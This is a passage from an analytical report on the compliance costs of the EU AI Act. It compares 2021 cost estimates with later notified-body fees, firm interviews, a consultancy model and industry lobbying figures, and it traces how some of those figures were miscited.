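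These assumptions put compliance costs on the high side, but the investment figure is also high, which lowers the percentages. It includes the price of buying all the chips outright and, for every model size, the same €41 million for staff, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. Staff make up two thirds of the investment for the 10^24 model. A developer that spent only €10 million on staff for that model would face compliance costs of nearly 3% of its investment.

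The analysis also prices a text that never became law: Article 28b of the Parliament's June 2023 position, which The Future Society chose as the heaviest version under negotiation. The final Act requires no quality management system for models and requires risk evaluations only for the top tier, so in those respects it should cost less. But the analysis leaves out the copyright policy and incident reporting. The Future Society was also campaigning for stricter rules at the time, which is a reason to be cautious about its word "negligible". Even large errors would barely change the total, though. A hundred models a year at €1.4 million each would cost €140 million, and in 2023 The Future Society counted only ten models above 10^24 worldwide.

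### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules, which account for nearly all the cost in both 2021 estimates, do not apply yet.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (for models already on the market, 2 August 2027) |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 (for marking by generators already on the market, 2 December 2026) |
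| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on AI models only in summer 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The duties on deployers and the requirement for a fundamental rights assessment will apply from the dates set for high-risk systems.

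The European Union attributes the delay to missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and concedes that these caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", but it gives no figure. Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gained time for itself. She is largely right about coverage, since the list of high-risk uses is unchanged, but a little harsh on the product rules and the relief for small firms. The 2024 Act let only microenterprises simplify their quality management system, and the amendments extend this to small and medium-sized firms that have no partner or linked companies.

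The forecast ended in 2025, and by the end of that year no company had a legal duty to meet the high-risk requirements. The compliance cost imposed by the law itself was therefore zero under both Mueller's method and the Commission's, although some firms chose to spend money preparing early. The outcome cannot show who was right, and the figures make sense only as estimates of what the rules would cost once in force.

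The market will be different by then. If European spending on AI merely stayed at the €66.3 billion that the upper forecast gives for 2025, five years of high-risk rules would cost about €3.7 billion at a 10% share and €9.3 billion at the start-up share, before conformity assessment. The costs will also arrive gradually, because a system already on the market before the deadline stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. This exemption gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The support study's model fits this arrangement quite well because it includes costs only for newly built systems.

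## What compliance costs per system

The cost per system is harder to update than the share of AI the law covers. Providers of high-risk systems don't have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest, so few have actual costs to report. The newer evidence consists of a price list, two sets of interviews and a consultancy's model. Several other figures that look new come from the 2021 support study.

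### One notified body's prices

In *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), the British standards and certification company BSI lists €2,390 a day for assessing a quality management system under the Act and €4,356 a day for assessing one AI system's technical documentation, data and models. BSI was not yet a notified body for AI when it issued the list in October, so these are the fees it intended to charge.

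Haataja and Bryson estimate that a third-party assessment would cost €3,000–7,500, which is enough for 1.3 to 3.1 days at the lower rate. But their figure covers a review of documentation, and at BSI's rate for that work it is enough for only 0.7 to 1.7 days. BSI charges for at least three days, or €13,068. A microenterprise gets 20% off but would still pay €10,454.

Part of the gap comes from BSI's higher rate, which works out at about €545 an hour, compared with the €400 assumed in the 2021 figure. The rest comes from the number of hours, though this comparison is a little unfair to Haataja and Bryson because BSI's fee can also cover an examination of the data and the model. The support study's examination of a single product is a closer match. It included 49 hours of outside work for €18,200, which would cost about €26,700 at BSI's rate. Renda and colleagues had warned that assessments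 might cost much more in the law's early years, because the expense of training staff and buying equipment could keep small notified bodies out of the market.

A provider's first system costs far more than the next one because BSI must also assess the provider's quality management system. BSI decides how many days this assessment will take after it sees the application. The table below assumes 21 to 42 days, the range implied by Koen Cobbaert's 2021 figures for a company of 100 people.

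| BSI fee | First system | Each further system |
|---|---|---|
| Application, or change to an existing certificate | €6,535 | €1,088–3,265 |
| Quality management system, 21–42 days | €50,190–100,380 | Extra days, if any |
| Documentation, data and models, three days | €13,068 | €13,068 |
| Annual fee, lowest tier | €2,720 | None |
| Total after the 10% discount for medium-sized firms | €65,262–110,433 | €12,740–14,700 |

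For the audit and the documentation review alone, BSI would charge this company about 40–60% more than Cobbaert estimated. The total for an additional system is a minimum, because BSI says the length of the audit depends partly on the number of AI systems, and a complex system may need more than three days of review.

Few providers will pay these fees, because biometric systems are the only listed high-risk use that may need an outside assessment. One company's list prices are also weak evidence of what assessors in general will charge.

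### What firms expect to pay

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The organisations had between 5 and about 4,000 employees. This is the German AI Association study that industry groups now cite most often on cost, although it is mainly about technical standards and covers cost in two paragraphs.

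Those paragraphs contain several separate estimates:

- Some providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time.
- One medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000.
- Legal technology companies put their annual costs at €200,000–300,000.

Kilian and colleagues do not give an average or say how many of the 23 organisations offered a figure. They also don't report how many products the companies sell, so readers cannot convert the annual sums into a cost per system. The sums are forecasts, made before the standards explaining how to comply were finished. One manufacturer could document its development process but did not know which performance tests would be acceptable. Some of the expected cost therefore comes from this uncertainty and should fall once the standards exist.

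The €100,000 staffing estimate is still useful. The support study allowed only €62,400 a year for the employee who maintains a quality management system, at a wage that its workshop participants considered too low. The higher estimate suggests that they were right, unless the firms had more than one person in mind. The legal technology estimate may also include the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, which Renda and colleagues excluded from the study because the need for them varies so much between firms.

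Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, which wants longer deadlines and financial support for small firms. He also runs CertifAI, an AI testing company where Ebel works. The association gains from high estimates of the burden, and CertifAI gains if firms take the rules seriously. Even so, Kilian and colleagues wrote that these costs might seem reasonable for providers of high-risk systems. They worried more about firms outside the high-risk group that would follow the same rules voluntarily to reassure customers.

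The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the other interview study, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025). Costas was responsible for the empirical part, which consisted of 15 interviews in September and October 2025, most of them 38 to 55 minutes long, and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers chose a varied group of interviewees, including companies and civil society groups. The German AI Association supported the study and gave the team access to its networks. The two interview studies are not independent of each other, because Kilian is an author of both.

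The interviewees described the sources of cost but gave no amounts. A small legal technology firm expected a heavy financial burden from the high-risk rules, including payments for expert opinions, and each round of development now needed an extra legal review. The head of a health technology company said a start-up in her field must hire a regulatory officer on its first day, along with a chief technology officer. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, complained more about keeping 20 or 50 documents up to date than about writing them. This fits Haataja and Bryson's 2021 view that keeping documentation current would be one of the two main challenges.

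The interviews also give some evidence on the business-as-usual share, for which the support study had no survey. The bank N26 estimated an overlap of about 90% between the Act's conformity assessment and German rules on risk management in banks. Tiplu, a medical software company, regarded human oversight as the only really new requirement. Both statements support the Commission's argument that regulated firms already do most of the work. But N26 expected to document the same controls twice and Tiplu feared a second audit, so the interviews don't support the Commission's claim that such firms would face no additional costs.

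Recruitment software is the closest case to the applicant-ranking example. The head of research at Empion, a company in that field, said the requirements were by no means unfeasible, since her company already regarded such documentation as part of good engineering. But she also called compliance virtually impossible for smaller companies. Both remarks can be true if the cost depends mainly on the practices a firm already has in place.

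The *Stellungnahme KIBV Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) in March 2026, describes an industrial company's spending on staff and consultants and a legal technology firm's struggle with about a thousand pages of rules. It calls these cases "representative, not exceptional", but they come from interviews with a few selected firms, which cannot establish that they are typical.

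### Intellera's model of a small firm

The most detailed later model is in *The AI Act*, a paper from the consultancy Intellera that dates from late 2022, when the law was still a draft. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues calculated the annual cost for a hypothetical provider with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue, 15% of which it spends on research and development.

| Scenario | How the cost arises | Annual cost | Share of revenue |
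|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The support study's rate applied to all revenue, plus one conformity assessment | €3,977,779 | 17.3% |
| 2 | The same rate applied to research and development only, plus one assessment | €610,947 | 2.7% |
| 3 | Software €146,400, compliance work €138,000, one assessment €16,800 | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| 3b | Scenario 3 with help from publicly funded innovation hubs | €229,444 | 1.0% |

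The second scenario differs from the first because of a serious criticism of the support study, whose market forecasts include professional services, customer services and, in one case, hardware. Pellegrino and colleagues argued that such sales have little to do with compliance costs, which arise when a firm develops a system. If they are right, Mueller's €31 billion and the Commission's much lower total are both too high, because both are based on those forecasts. Pellegrino and colleagues also thought the study underestimated costs by leaving out the risk management system that the draft law required, though their own scenarios leave it out too.

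Haataja and Bryson's preferred estimate is Scenario 3, and about 30% of it comes from 2021. The €16,800 for a conformity assessment is the lower of the two prices in the support study. The software total includes €71,400 for a quality management platform, but in the support study that sum paid for an employee and a yearly audit. The other software fees, €25,000 for managing data and €50,000 for managing AI, come from market research and conversations with experts.

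The €138,000 for compliance work is 4% of research and development, the middle of a 2–6% range for which the paper gives no data. Across the full range, the total would be between €232,200 and €370,200. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, 4% is €6,800, which falls within Haataja and Bryson's €6,000–7,000. The two estimates may not be independent, because the Commission had already published 4–5% for the same work, and Pellegrino and colleagues do not explain where their evidence came from.

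The model is more useful for separating the cost of the first system from that of later ones. The firm's development budget would cover about 20 systems at €170,000 each. Spread over all of them, scenario 3 comes to less than €15,000 per system. If the firm had only one high-risk system, it might still need all €146,400 of software, and keeping that system compliant would cost about €170,000 a year, as much as building it. A twenty-first system would add only €6,800 of compliance work, plus an outside assessment if the law required one. The model understates assessment costs because it includes only one assessment, however many systems the firm builds. Including one for each system would raise the cost of scenario 2 to about €935,000.

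Scenario 3b reduces the firm's bill by almost a quarter because the hubs take over all of the record-keeping and half of the work of informing users. Most of that saving is a cost shifted to the taxpayer. Intellera discussed the model with several small firms but acknowledged that it needed empirical validation. The summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform includes three of the four results without that warning.

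### Old figures in new documents

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include 108 large corporations, puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year if 10% of AI products are subject to it. Its *The Executive Brief* (2025) cites the 2021 support study, where that figure is the upper estimate for the global AI industry in 2025, assuming the whole world had to follow the EU's rules. The matching figure for Europe is €726 million, or about €1.5 billion with conformity assessment.

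In March 2026 DIGITALEUROPE's director general used the €3.3 billion figure again while asking legislators to postpone the high-risk rules and move several industries out of them. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, calls the figure DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate and writes as though companies were already paying it. The €31 billion appears only in the headline, without a source or time period, and is almost certainly Mueller's five-year total from 2021. The article also uses two more of Mueller's numbers without naming him, a 40% loss of profit for small firms and a 20% fall in AI investment.

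Bonefeld-Dahl also writes that a company with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. Her lower figure rounds up €319,000, the support study's highest estimate for a firm of that size with no quality management system. Her article concerns makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment, who she says already follow the strictest product rules in the world. The study's range for firms with a quality management system, about €159,000–202,000, should therefore fit many of them better.

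She cites Kilian and colleagues for the €600,000 figure, but it does not appear in their account of costs. Her footnote lists €300,000 a year for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to €600,000, but they come from different companies. The sum also mixes annual costs with a certification bill, and it probably counts staff twice, since the legal technology firms' totals would normally include staff costs.

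DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), published a day earlier, instead explains the €600,000 as the 2021 baseline of €319,000 plus the costs of staff, certification and management time, which it says the baseline missed. Adding the staff and certification costs to the baseline gives €619,000. This has the same flaw, because the 2021 figure already includes an employee and an outside audit. The statement also attributes the €319,000 to the Commission's impact assessment, the same confusion of documents that CEPS had criticised in Mueller's report five years earlier. It attributes annual costs of up to €150,000 to the Commission as well, although the support study's figure for a company twice as large is €71,400.

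Other publications repeat such figures with less and less of their context. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI website, presents the German interview estimates as a general cost for small and medium-sized firms, starting at about €200,000 a year. Kilian and colleagues reported €100,000 for staff at some providers, so €200,000 is not the bottom of their range. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports the €320,000–600,000 as the association's estimate. In December 2025, dotmagazine gave €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year, as the cost of a quality management system for small and medium-sized firms. Those are Cobbaert's figures for a company of 100 people, and the first amount also covers information security and getting one product through assessment.

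### The 2021 figures and the best later evidence

In the table, "measured" means a published price. The firms' figures are expectations about rules that do not yet apply to them.

| Cost | 2021 figure | Best later evidence | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for one €170,000 system | €6,000–7,000 (Haataja and Bryson); €29,277 (Renda and colleagues) | €6,800 (Pellegrino and colleagues) | Estimated, with no data given |
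| Outside review of one system's documentation | €3,000–7,500 | At least €13,068, which can include data and models (BSI) | Measured |
| Outside examination of one product, 49 hours | €18,200 | About €26,700 (BSI's rate) | Price measured, hours estimated |
| Audit of the quality management system, 100 employees | €32,550–65,100 | €50,190–100,380 before discount (BSI's rate) | Price measured, days estimated |
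| First product at a 100-person firm with no quality management system | €264,400–401,450 in the first year | More than €200,000 for certification alone at one medical technology firm (Kilian and colleagues) | Estimated by the firm |
| Yearly upkeep for the whole firm | €71,400 | About €100,000 for staff; €200,000–300,000 in all at legal technology firms (Kilian and colleagues) | Estimated by the firms |
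| Self-assessment | €0 in outside fees | One legal technology firm expects to pay for expert opinions (Hacker and colleagues) | No amount given |
| Human oversight by the deployer | €5,000–8,000 a year | Tiplu, a provider, calls it the only really new requirement (Hacker and colleagues) | No amount given |
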